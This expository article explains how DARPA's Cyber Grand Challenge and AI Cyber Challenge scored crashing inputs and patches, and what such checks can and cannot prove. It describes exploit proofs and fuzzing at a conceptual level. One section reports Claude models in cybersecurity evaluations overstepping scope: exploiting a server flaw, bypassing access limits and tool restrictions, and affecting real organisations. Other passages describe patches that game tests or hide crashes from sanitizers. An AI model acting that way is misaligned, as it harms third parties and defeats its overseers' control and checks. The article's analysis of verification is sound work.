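# Crashing inputs and tested patches: checking the output of autonomous cybersecurity systems

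## The two DARPA competitions and what they asked machines to produce

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military, has run two competitions in which computer systems had to find security flaws in software and repair them without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. In both, DARPA called the entrants cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). Teams spent months or years building them but could only watch once an event had started.

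A CRS mainly had to submit an input that made a flawed program visibly misbehave and a repaired version of that program. A referee can run both. The exact requirements changed from one event to the next.

### The basic terms, in one example

In an invented example, a program receives messages over a network. Each message starts with one byte giving the length of a name, followed by the name. The parser, the part of the program that takes messages apart, sets aside a 16-byte buffer of memory for the name and then copies in as many bytes as the first byte specifies. The programmer forgot to check that this number is no more than 16. A message with the length 5 and the name "Alice" causes no trouble, but if the length is 40 and the name is forty letter As, the parser fills the buffer with the first 16 and writes the other 24 over whatever the program keeps in the memory next to it.

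The missing comparison is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that lets whoever controls the input make the program do something it should not. The effect depends on what was stored beyond the buffer, which is often the address where the program should resume after the parser finishes. If the letters overwrite that address, the processor jumps to a place that holds no code and the operating system stops the program, which is called a **crash**. An attacker who chooses the 24 bytes carefully can put a working address there and take over the program. An input that does this is an **exploit**. The forty As don't take over the program, but they show that the flaw is real, and the competitions call such a demonstration a **proof of vulnerability** (PoV).

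**Fuzzing** can find the forty As without any understanding of the code. It means running a program on many generated inputs and keeping the ones that make it fail. A fuzzer that starts from the "Alice" message and changes bytes at random will eventually increase the first byte. Since the parser may be deep inside a large program, testers write a **harness**, a small program that passes a block of bytes directly to the parser. They also build the software with a **sanitizer**, extra checking code that stops the program with an error report as soon as it writes outside the buffer. Without a sanitizer, a 17-letter name might corrupt a single byte with no visible effect.

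A **patch** is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Here, one line that rejects the message if the length exceeds 16 would be enough. But a patch that rejected every message would stop the forty As too, so a referee also needs **functional tests**, which check that the program still does its job. One test might send "Alice" and check that the program returns "Alice". Another might send a name of exactly 16 letters, which would catch a patch that rejected lengths of 16 or more.

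### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014–2016

The contest opened in 2014 with 104 teams, of which 28 reached the main qualifying event, according to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by one of the finalists. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the archive of the contest, records that several groups wrote new programs for it, so no existing software was used. The programs were network services for tasks such as file transfer, written in C or C++, and each had at least one memory-corruption flaw that a message from the network could reach. The overflowing parser is the same kind of program. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA supplied, so their flaws posed no danger outside the contest.

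The qualifying event took place on 3 June 2015. Each CRS received 131 binaries (compiled programs without their source code) and had 24 hours to work on them. For some binaries, it also received a small recording of network traffic, from which it could infer the program's purpose. According to DARPA (2015), similar contests for humans usually set about ten pieces of software over 48 hours. The organisers knew of 590 flaws in the 131 programs, and at least one team fixed each of them. Like most of DARPA's headline numbers, that figure combines the results of all the teams.

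Seven systems advanced to the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It was a game of capture the flag, a hacking contest in which each player defends a set of services while attacking the other players' copies of them. The machines stood on a stage, cut off from outside networks, and played 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours. The organisers brought 82 programs in and out of play on a fixed schedule. Each round had 270 seconds of play and at least 30 more for scoring. During play, the referee sent each program up to 1,050 functional tests, mixed in with the rivals' attacks. A machine could deploy a **replacement binary**, its own patched version of a service, but the service then went offline for a round, during which the other six machines could download the new version and look for vulnerabilities in it.

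DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, the winner. Xandra, from the TECHx team of the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second, and Mechanical Phish, by the Santa Barbara team Shellphish, came third. DARPA listed the other four, Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy, without ranking them. The top three scored 270,042, 262,036 and 254,452, and less than 11% separated first from last, as Communications of the ACM reported. Mayhem then entered the human capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, the hacker conference next door, and finished last of 15. Among the seven machines, the University of Virginia ranks Mayhem sixth in both attack and defense but first in availability, meaning that it kept its services up and working.

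### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA's second competition, AIxCC, used real open-source projects in C and Java instead of purpose-built binaries, and the systems no longer attacked each other. The organisers planted flaws in the projects and gave the systems the source code, and the systems had to find and fix as many flaws as they could. They could also use large language models (LLMs), which had not existed in usable form in 2016. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest with credits and technical help.

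The semifinal, in August 2024, used five projects: the Linux kernel, the build server Jenkins, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite and the document reader Apache Tika. DARPA (2024) announced that the systems together found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). Seven teams advanced, and each received $2 million to spend a year improving its system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, put the starting field at 42 teams, while DARPA reported receiving nearly 40 systems, presumably because a few teams never submitted one.

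*SoK* is the fullest study of the final. People from Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, and from the winning team helped write it, so it draws on the competition database but is not independent. It puts the scored round at about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credit, and no access to its system during the round. There were 53 tasks, five of them unscored because they came without a harness. The 48 scored tasks drew on 24 projects, from the image-metadata library libexif, at 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, at 4.9 million. In 16 of them the CRS had twelve hours to search a whole codebase; in the other 32 it had six hours to look for flaws that a particular set of changes had introduced or exposed. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, most of them hand-made imitations of past flaws. Eight tasks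 had no planted vulnerabilities and were included only to test whether a system would find a real one.

DARPA announced the result on 8 August 2025. Zhang and colleagues give the full scores:

| Place | Team | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 |
| 3 | Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 |
| 4 | All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 |
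| 5 | Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 |
| 7 | Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 |

The ranking partly reflects which systems kept running. The round had seven phases. Buttercup shows no activity after the third, and RoboDuck shows none after the fourth. Atlantis built most of its lead while they were inactive. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed.

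DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per successful task. They also found some flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so some sources still give lower percentages. One sentence in the announcement wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, when it is a share of all 63. The systems patched about 80% of the 54 planted flaws they found.

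An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws when Zhang and colleagues later ran it on the harnesses known to lead to a flaw, with 16 processor cores on each harness and up to six hours per run. These were laboratory conditions, with none of the scheduling a real CRS has to do. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of the difference.

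### What each event required

None of the four events exactly followed the pattern of finding a flaw, proving it and fixing it, with credit for completing all three.

| Event | What proved a flaw | Could a patch score without the team's own PoV? | Could a PoV score without a patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 qualifier | An input that crashed the original program | Yes | No |
| 2016 final | A controlled crash of a rival's program, or a leak of secret bytes from it | Yes | Yes |
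| 2024 semifinal | An input that set off a sanitizer, plus the code change at fault | No | Yes |
| 2025 final | An input that reliably caused a crash through a harness | Yes | Yes |

The qualifier's scoring put defence first. According to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' explanation of their scoring, an entry earned nothing, however good its PoV, unless its replacement binary stopped at least one of the attacks that the program's author had prepared. An entry with a sound replacement scored even without a PoV, and a working PoV doubled its points. The PoV only had to end the program with one of the fault signals that an operating system raises when, for example, a program accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, so a crude input like the forty As would have been enough.

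In the 2016 final, a PoV had to do more. It was now a program that attacked a particular opponent, either by crashing the target with two of the processor's registers set to values agreed beforehand, to represent taking control of the machine, or by reading four bytes from a secret page of memory, to represent stealing data. The requirements for defence became looser. The organisers stopped using their own prepared attacks, which they did not expect to work on programs that the machines had rewritten, and counted only rivals' successful attacks. A machine that changed nothing therefore still earned points, and if no rival broke in, it earned the same security points as one with a perfect patch.

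DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required a CRS to first submit an input that triggered the flaw, the name of the sanitizer the input was expected to trigger, and the identifier of the commit (the recorded change to the code) that had introduced the flaw. If all three were correct, the scoring server returned an identifier for the vulnerability. Every patch had to include such an identifier, so a CRS that could repair a flaw but could not produce an input to trigger it could not submit the repair.

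Zhang and colleagues list this among the lessons of the semifinal, because it held back systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. For 2025 the organisers let teams submit a PoV or a patch without the other. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) requires a PoV to include the input bytes, the name of the harness and the build settings. It requires a patch to be a diff, a list of the lines to remove and add in the C or Java source. A team could earn more by correctly declaring that a particular patch and PoV belonged to the same flaw, but it lost points if the declaration was wrong.

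The final had one further task, which involved no crashing input. The organisers sent out 13 **SARIF reports**, which describe suspected flaws in a standard format. Eight were valid and five were not. A CRS had to judge each report correct or incorrect and give a reason in plain text. These verdicts were worth the fewest points of anything a system could submit.

Teams could submit a patch without a PoV, but a patch scored only if it stopped the known crashing inputs for at least one vulnerability. DARPA pooled those inputs from all seven teams and from its own challenge authors, so every patch that earned points had been tested against a PoV, though it might be a rival's. Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse all built systems that would submit a patch without a PoV of their own. According to its competitor Team Atlanta, Theori scored with three correct patches submitted this way. Team Atlanta's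 system could have done the same, but the team chose to submit only patches that it had tested on a crash.

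## Why the organisers wanted results that could be checked without trusting the system

In both competitions, the referee scored each result by running it, however the system had reached it. Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge, chose this approach for practical reasons. They worried about dishonest contestants but never had to decide whether a machine's reasoning was reliable.

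### What the scoring had to achieve

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) describe the manual analysis of software as an artisan's work, in which a skilled person may spend weeks or months on one problem. DARPA hoped to remove this bottleneck with machines that would write patches and attack signatures themselves. If an expert had to review each patch or signature before anyone could use it, the expert's speed would still limit the process.

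The designers wanted the scoring to be automatic, fair, resistant to collusion and relevant to real-world security. The contest would generate far more submissions than a panel could read, so no score could depend on expert judgment.

To keep the competition fair, DARPA would neither prescribe nor forbid any way of finding flaws. It could penalise a property of the product, such as a replacement binary that used too much memory, but not how the product was made. A judge who had to follow each system's reasoning would probably have favoured methods whose reasoning people can read. Judging the product by running it avoids that bias. Zhang and colleagues report that language models wrote more than 90% of the code in the system the FuzzingBrain team entered in the 2025 final. This made no difference to how the referee scored it.

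The concern about collusion came from the qualifier, which was online and open to many teams. One team could have registered many fake teams to submit attacks it already knew how to block, making its own defence look stronger than it was. This is why a replacement binary had to stop at least one attack prepared by the program's author. To keep the contest realistic, the designers also penalised teams for slowing a service down or taking it offline, since real defenders reject security products that cause these problems.

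Price and colleagues also wanted the automatic scoring to give the same results if a round was run again with the same inputs, so they drew all the randomness available to the programs and attacks from a generator with a known starting value. Elapsed time was the hardest thing to measure repeatably. They managed it only after moving all of the infrastructure to another operating system, FreeBSD, and tuning it carefully.

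DARPA kept most of these aims for its second competition. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), a draft of the semifinal scoring, cites the earlier designers and lists automated evaluation, neutrality between methods and real-world relevance among its objectives. It also says that teams should work on finding and repairing flaws rather than on defeating the scoring algorithm.

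The draft also shows a drawback of scoring by machine. DARPA wanted patches that a project's maintainers would accept, but it knew of no widely agreed way to measure this. Instead, it proposed a 5% bonus for patches that passed a linter, a program that checks code for poor style and common mistakes. It also proposed a "Proof of Understanding", in which each system would identify the lines of code that contributed to a flaw, but those lines would not affect the score.

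### Crashing inputs and programs that do nothing

Price and colleagues point out that no existing technique can list every exploitable flaw in a program. A referee therefore cannot judge a repair by counting the flaws that remain, so Price and colleagues treated security as relative and measured it with attacks. They call an input that makes the program misbehave the "most indisputable" way to prove that a vulnerability exists.

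Someone reading the code of the parser from the earlier example might suspect an overflow, while a colleague might reply that another part of the program surely checks the length first. If one of them sends the forty As and the program crashes, that settles the disagreement, and anyone who doubts the result can send them again.

Security cannot be demonstrated as simply. If the referee had measured only resistance to attack, the best replacement binary would have been an empty one, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The designers therefore had each program's author supply a generator of functional tests, each containing an input and the logic for judging the response. They also measured processing time, memory use and file size.

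Less extreme versions of the empty program are harder to catch. A C program must call a function named free to return memory it has finished using, and returning the same memory twice is a common vulnerability called a double free. A patch that deletes every call to free removes the double free, but the program then never returns any memory and may eventually run out. A short test might not last long enough to show this. DARPA gave this patch as an example of a "Superman defense", an unrealistic repair that hides a problem, and warned the 2025 finalists that such patches could disqualify them.

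### What one run can settle

Let P be the original program, X the set of all inputs that someone could send it, and bad(P, x) the statement that P misbehaves on input x. A PoV supports this claim:

∃ x ∈ X : bad(P, x)

In words, there is at least one input on which P misbehaves. Logicians call this an existential claim. The PoV is a *witness* to it, an object that lets someone else confirm the claim directly. A single run that ends in a crash is enough. The proof is equally good whether the system found the input by careful reasoning, by luck or by acting on a mistaken theory of the program.

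A patch turns P into a new program, P′. If L is the set of legitimate inputs, those that the program is supposed to handle, then a correct patch makes this claim:

(∀ x ∈ X : ¬bad(P′, x)) and (∀ x ∈ L : P′(x) = P(x))

No input makes the patched program misbehave, and on every legitimate input it does what the original did. If a program has several flaws, the first half covers only misbehaviour caused by the flaw that the patch addresses. Both halves are universal claims, about every member of a set. By running the program, a referee can establish only something much weaker:

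(∀ x ∈ K : ¬bad(P′, x)) and (∀ x ∈ T : P′(x) = P(x))

Here K is the referee's finite set of crashing inputs, and T is the finite set of functional tests. Even for the small parser, K and T cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 10⁹⁶ different strings of forty bytes, and a referee that ran a billion tests a second would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Some programs can be checked without trying every input, but it follows from Alan Turing's work on computability that no single procedure can do this for every possible program.

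A patch that rejects only the length 40 passes every test in the example. It stops the forty As, and the program still returns "Alice" and the 16-letter name. But a message with a 41-letter name still overflows the buffer. Researchers who work on automatic repair call this *overfitting*, because the patch fits the tests instead of removing the flaw. In its draft for the semifinal, DARPA hoped to reduce overfitting by keeping some of the tests private. A system can't tailor a patch to tests it hasn't seen, although keeping tests private doesn't make them cover more cases.

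False claims about patches are easier to refute than false claims about vulnerabilities. One new crashing input shows that a patch has failed, but a thousand harmless inputs don't rule out a vulnerability. A referee that runs programs can therefore prove that a flaw is real or that a patch is bad, but not that a program has no flaws or that a patch is good.

After the 2025 final, Zhang and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to estimate how many bad patches pass automatic checks. They gave the organisers' crashing inputs to Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and to a much simpler patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. They checked automatically that each patched program built, no longer crashed on the input and passed the functional tests. Experts then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the simpler agent. Claude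 Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and reviewing them took a person-week.

### Checking an answer instead of its producer

Computer scientists had studied similar arrangements long before the first DARPA competition. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checkers*, which test whether a program's answer is right each time someone uses it, because proving that the program is right on every input can be very hard. Kurt Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, traces the general idea back to the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi, who applied it to multiplication.

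A *certifying algorithm* makes the check easier by producing a witness along with each answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes the general form, in which the algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w. A separate checker then receives all three and accepts them only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

One of its examples is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 15 and 21 is 3. Anyone can confirm that 3 divides both, but the claim also rules out every larger number. To make that part checkable, the extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns two multipliers, 3 and −2, for which 3 × 15 − 2 × 21 = 3. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 must also divide the left side, which equals 3, so it can't be larger than 3.

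A universal claim can thus be as easy to check as an existential one if it comes with the right witness. Ideally an algorithm has a witness for every answer it might give. Mehlhorn's example is a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. If they are, the program outputs a colouring, and if not, it outputs a loop with an odd number of points, around which two colours can't alternate. A bug finder can supply a crashing input when it reports a flaw, but it has no witness when it reports nothing, so the user can't tell whether the tested program has no flaws or the search failed.

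*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, provides the missing kind of witness for some properties of programs. The recipient of a program states a safety policy, for example that the code must never write outside its own memory. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the recipient checks the proof with a small program before running the code. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the tool that constructed the proof. For the parser, a single proof would cover every length, including 40 and 41.

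The competition organisers asked for tested patches rather than proofs. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, explains that formal verification, unlike testing, guarantees the absence of errors, but that it is impractical for most real-world programs. A proof of memory safety also wouldn't show that a patch had preserved the program's intended behaviour. Proving that would require an exact description of what the program should do on every legitimate input, and few software projects have one. Price and colleagues say that their tests in effect created a specification that a machine could check, but it covered only the cases in the tests.

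### What people still have to trust

Someone who doesn't trust a CRS still has to trust the tools that check its output. In certifying algorithms, the checker is small. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes its checkers as so simple that their correctness is evident, and treats a formal proof of the checker as a further level of trust. DARPA's much larger checker depended on a compiler, a sanitizer, a fuzzing engine and an operating system, and nobody has proved that combination correct.

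Whether an input is judged valid can depend on how it is run. In the 2025 final, a flaw the organisers had planted in systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would see the crash. According to Zhang and colleagues, systems that ran an input only once discarded valid proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) as failures.

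Sanitizers detect only particular kinds of error. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d caused an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. AddressSanitizer, the standard tool for memory errors, doesn't detect this. Several teams had included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which does, but only Trail of Bits' Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

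The referee also tests a compiled program on a particular machine, and the same code can behave differently elsewhere. In 2016, one team exploited this by adding to its patches a decoy flaw that rivals could trigger in their analysis tools but not on the contest's hardware.

Functional tests can be incomplete, and a patch might tamper with them. For the 2025 final, DARPA prohibited patches that passed by changing the test code or that removed a crash by changing the harness. It also classed as malicious any patch that hid a flaw from the sanitizer, for instance by starting a separate process where the crash would go unnoticed. The organisers reserved the right to review submissions by hand after the round.

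Finally, someone has to decide which flaws the check should detect. A login page that accepts any password has a serious flaw, but it doesn't crash, so it would have counted in the 2025 final only if someone had written a harness or sanitizer that turned the flaw into a crash. An input can also crash a harness because of an error in the harness rather than in the software being tested. DARPA gave no points for such a PoV, even if it was reproducible.

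Anyone using these results still has to trust a good deal, including the checking equipment, but that equipment is the same for every contestant, so people can examine it once and use it many times. Shellphish's Artiphishell alone had 53 components, some built around commercial language models whose workings the team couldn't inspect. Auditing seven such systems would have been a much larger job than auditing the shared equipment, and a team could have made its audit out of date by changing a prompt.

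Eric Drexler argued more generally in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could safely use very capable AI systems they don't trust, partly by having several different systems answer a question and criticise one another's answers. This could help with questions that have no equivalent of a crashing input, but it is a weaker check because it depends on at least one system detecting and reporting the mistake. Systems trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

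### Outputs and conduct

A PoV doesn't show where it came from. If a person had secretly typed in the forty As during the contest, or a CRS had stolen them from a rival's server, the parser would have crashed in the same way. DARPA therefore needed separate rules about how the systems behaved, and separate ways to enforce them.

In its 2014 rules, DARPA promised safeguards against secret human help but refused to describe them, because teams that knew the methods might get round them. It also promised to log all the data each machine generated in the final, including network traffic and modified programs, and to publish the logs.

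For the 2025 final, DARPA restricted each system's network access to the competition's interface, approved commercial language models and whatever it needed to build and run the harnesses. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on the winning system, describes the same restrictions. DARPA also required records of how each system used language models, audited the results and threatened to disqualify any team that evaded the network limits or tampered with the infrastructure.

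A test in 2026 showed what can happen without such limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. A flag is as easy to check as a PoV, since it either matches the right answer or doesn't. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs and its actions affected real people and organisations, which a list of captured flags would not have revealed.

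Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. They also bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their web-reading tool. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

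A month earlier, in its assessment of more serious incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic had identified a recurring problem of "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A checker that examines only the final result can't detect recklessness, and may reward it if the harmful shortcut leads to a correct answer.

The responses to these incidents resembled DARPA's precautions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. For the incidents it had assessed in September, Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, wide-ranging access to transcripts, which record what the models did at each step.

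## How a crashing input is checked

A PoV shows that at least one input makes a program misbehave, so the referee needs a definition of misbehavior. DARPA used a different definition in each of the 2015 qualifier, the 2016 final and the 2025 final.

### The 2015 qualifier: a fault signal

A PoV in the qualifier was an XML file that scripted one side of a network conversation. The referee started the original program, played the script to it and checked how it ended. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists three signals that counted as proof. An operating system sends SIGSEGV when a program tries to access memory it may not use, SIGILL when the processor reaches bytes that are not a valid instruction, and SIGBUS when the hardware can't carry out a memory access.

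For the example parser, the script would send 41 bytes, the number 40 followed by forty As. Four of the As overwrite the address where the program should resume, so the program crashes with SIGSEGV.

Most operating systems let a program catch such a signal and exit normally. A team could have used this to hide a flaw from the referee without repairing it. DECREE, the contest's operating system, had only seven system calls and no way to handle signals, as Shellphish (2016) noted in a talk about its machine.

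The same talk sums up the qualifier's rule as "crash == exploit", which was generous. Suppose a program looks up a user, finds nobody and then tries to read that user's record at address zero. It crashes every time, but the attacker cannot influence the address, so the flaw often allows them only to stop the service. One competitor asked how DARPA would prove that every PoV in the qualifier could lead to arbitrary code execution. DARPA replied in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) that it did not claim this, because the effects of software flaws range from denial of service to code execution.

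### The 2016 final: control or disclosure

For the final, a PoV became a program that communicated with both the target and the referee. It could prove a vulnerability in two ways, both detailed in *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* by LegitBS, the group that ran DEF CON's human hacking contest at the time.

A **Type 1** PoV had to crash the target with values chosen by the referee in two registers. One was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other was any one of eight general-purpose registers, which the PoV could pick. The PoV first sent the referee a mask for each register, marking at least 20 of its 32 bits as bits the PoV would control. The referee replied with the values those bits should take, and the PoV then attacked.

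The forty As would fail this test. They always send the processor to the same address, 41414141 in hexadecimal, and the referee would almost certainly have specified a different one. To pass, the PoV must replace the four letters that land on the saved return address with the referee's number. It must also get the second number into a register. The same overflow can sometimes do this, because functions often save register contents next to the return address and restore them just before finishing.

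A Type 1 PoV is therefore a method for turning the pair of values the referee asks for into an input that makes the program crash with those values in its registers. If the referee picks the bits at random, an input that ignores the requested values will match all 40 bits about once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, or roughly one in a trillion. The crash at address zero fails for the same reason. One success is good evidence that the attacker can send the processor to an address of its choosing, which is usually the main step in taking over a program. Price and colleagues call Type 1 a proxy for remote code execution, since the PoV didn't have to run any code of its own. A real attacker would still need useful instructions at an address the flaw could reach.

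A **Type 2** PoV had to read secret data. According to *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, LegitBS's instructions for writers of the contest's programs, every program had a page of 4,096 pseudo-random bytes at a fixed, publicly known address. The PoV had to report any four consecutive bytes from this page. DECREE started a new copy of the program for each connection and filled the page with new bytes, so a PoV could not reuse bytes from an earlier attack. The page has 4,093 runs of four bytes, and there are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte values, so a blind guess would succeed about once in a million attempts.

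A leak like this can happen without a crash. In one of the contest's programs, which Jason Rogers of Narf Industries described for the archive, an off-by-one error leaves no room for the marker that ends a piece of text. The program sends its users a token, a string that identifies them. If the token is exactly 64 bytes long, the reply continues past the end of the token and includes the secret flag. A referee that checks only for fault signals could miss this leak.

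Defenders might have tried to protect the page by emptying it. To discourage this, the instructions urged authors to make their programs depend on the page's contents, for example by using them as a list of passwords or the map of a maze. A replacement binary that damaged the page would then fail functional tests. A program could reveal the page's contents in normal use, but the instructions warned authors that any four consecutive bytes would still count as proof, whether or not the author had meant to keep them secret.

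A PoV's type describes what it demonstrated, and one attack could be capable of both types. In round 8, ForAllSecure's machine attacked a program run by the team CSDS. Lunge Technology, which curates the contest archive, published a trace of what happened inside the target. The PoV changed a return address so that the program jumped into bytes it had just received from the network and ran them as instructions. The attack then read from the secret page. The archive records the PoV as Type 2, although the attacker had also gained control of the program.

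These proofs were much harder to produce than crashes. Shellphish reported that its machine generated 2,442 exploits, the shortest of which was 226 lines of C code. Of these, 1,709 worked every time, but they covered only 14 of the 82 programs.

### The 2025 final: bytes for a named harness

For the AIxCC final, DARPA went back to accepting a plain crash, whether or not an attacker could control it. This let it count flaws that would have failed in 2016. Zhang and colleagues classify four of the 63 planted vulnerabilities as null-pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use memory at or near address zero. A maintainer would still want to fix such a flaw, especially if a stranger could use it to stop a server.

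A PoV was now a block of bytes with instructions for running it. For the parser, a submission might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Challenge identifier | The code-change task for the parser's project |
| Harness | parse_message |
| Sanitizer | AddressSanitizer |
| Engine | libFuzzer |
| Architecture | x86_64 |
| Input | The byte 40, then forty As |

The engine is the fuzzing software that loads the harness and feeds it the bytes. The 2025 contest allowed only one engine and one processor architecture, and DARPA included the architecture field so that later contests could add other architectures. The choice of harness and sanitizer mattered more, because the same bytes may be harmless in another harness or trigger an error that another sanitizer doesn't detect.

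The competition server first checked that the submission was complete and returned a tracking number. It then reran the input, which could take much longer, and the organisers could review the result after the round. DARPA published the commands it would use to build and run each harness, so teams could try the check on their own systems. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, it had kept its scoring code private because it knew of no reliable way to protect the code from competitors who studied it to subvert it.

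When the referee builds the parser with AddressSanitizer, the compiler adds a check before the program's reads and writes. The sanitizer also surrounds each buffer with forbidden zones and keeps a table of which parts of memory the program may currently use. The parser copies the first 16 letters normally. Before it writes the seventeenth, the added check looks up the address in the table and stops the program because that address is forbidden. The report gives the kind of error, the line of code and the chain of function calls that led there. Since the program stops before it can overwrite the return address, a 17-letter name proves the overflow as well as a 40-letter name does.

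The crash then had to meet three conditions. First, it had to happen reliably. In the semifinal, DARPA had required that a sanitizer cause the crash, but it now accepted ordinary faults too.

It also had to reveal a problem in the project itself. Suppose the harness first copied the message into its own 32-byte buffer. The 41 bytes would overflow that buffer before the parser started. The referee could reliably reproduce the crash, but the parser's maintainers would have nothing to fix.

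The third condition applied only to tasks based on a code change. The crash had to be impossible before the change and possible after it, so a full check has to run the input on both versions. If the change deleted the parser's length check, the older version rejects the forty As and the newer one crashes, which makes the PoV valid. If the length check never existed, both versions crash and the PoV doesn't count for this task, even though the flaw is real. An old flaw could count if the change exposed it. DARPA's example is a new configuration setting that enables previously unreachable vulnerable code.

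### Detecting flaws that do not corrupt memory

Java checks every access to an array, so a Java version of the parser would raise an error at the seventeenth letter without accessing the neighbouring memory. Many serious flaws in Java programs instead let an attacker choose the file or command that a normal operation uses.

In a **path traversal**, for example, a program unpacks an archive into a folder, and the archive contains a file whose name begins with "../", which means "go up one folder". If the program doesn't check for those characters, it writes the file outside the intended folder, perhaps over its own settings. In a **command injection**, a program builds an operating system command from a user's text, and the user includes a command of their own. The program may finish normally in both cases, so a check that only detects crashes can miss them.

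A Java sanitizer turns these events into crashes. Jazzer, a widely used fuzzing tool for Java, attaches extra code to the library functions that open files or start other programs, which security researchers call *sinks*. The extra code runs before the real function and inspects what the program has passed to it. It detects a path traversal when the program tries to reach a marked location outside the folder where it should be working, and a command injection when the program tries to start another program with a made-up name. It then raises an error, and the run ends with a report that a referee can treat like any other crash.

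The made-up name serves much the same purpose as the referee's numbers in a Type 1 proof. No ordinary program would try to start a command with that name, so if the program under test does, the input must have determined the command. An attacker could then replace the harmless name with a real command. Unlike the numbers in 2016, the name can stay the same from run to run, because the program under test isn't designed to fool the referee.

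This made a large part of the Java contest possible. Of the 23 planted Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, four were path traversals, two were command injections, and three were server-side request forgeries, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker chooses. A sanitizer can catch the forgeries by watching network connections. Many of the other flaws made the program loop for too long or use too much memory. The engine can detect these without information about the specific flaw, by reporting a failure when the program exceeds a limit on time or memory.

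The detectors recognise only the sinks and markers built into them. An input that makes a program open the wrong file exposes a real weakness, but the detectors don't report it unless that file is the marked one. Team Atlanta and Shellphish both modified the Java sanitizers in their own systems. Shellphish made its version less strict, presumably so that its fuzzers would detect inputs that were close to working. The system would then have to turn such an input into one that triggered the organisers' version.

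### Getting the same crash again

A program may behave differently on the same input if it uses random numbers, depends on timing or keeps data in memory from an earlier run. This was already a problem in the Cyber Grand Challenge, where one competitor complained that some of its proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) did not work reliably. DARPA said its "high-reliability" harness for the qualifier might help, but that teams would be responsible for reliability in the final. Each attempt in the final could last no more than 15 seconds, and a PoV could not save information for the next attempt.

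Drawing all the randomness from a known seed makes a contest repeatable, but it raises the question of who picks the seed. It determined the contents of the secret page and the schedule of functional tests, so anyone who knew it in advance could have predicted both. DARPA's solution was to have each of the seven finalists contribute a phrase (Shellphish sent "Shell we play a game?") and to add a secret phrase of its own. It applied a hash function H, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can practically work backwards from, and combined the results:

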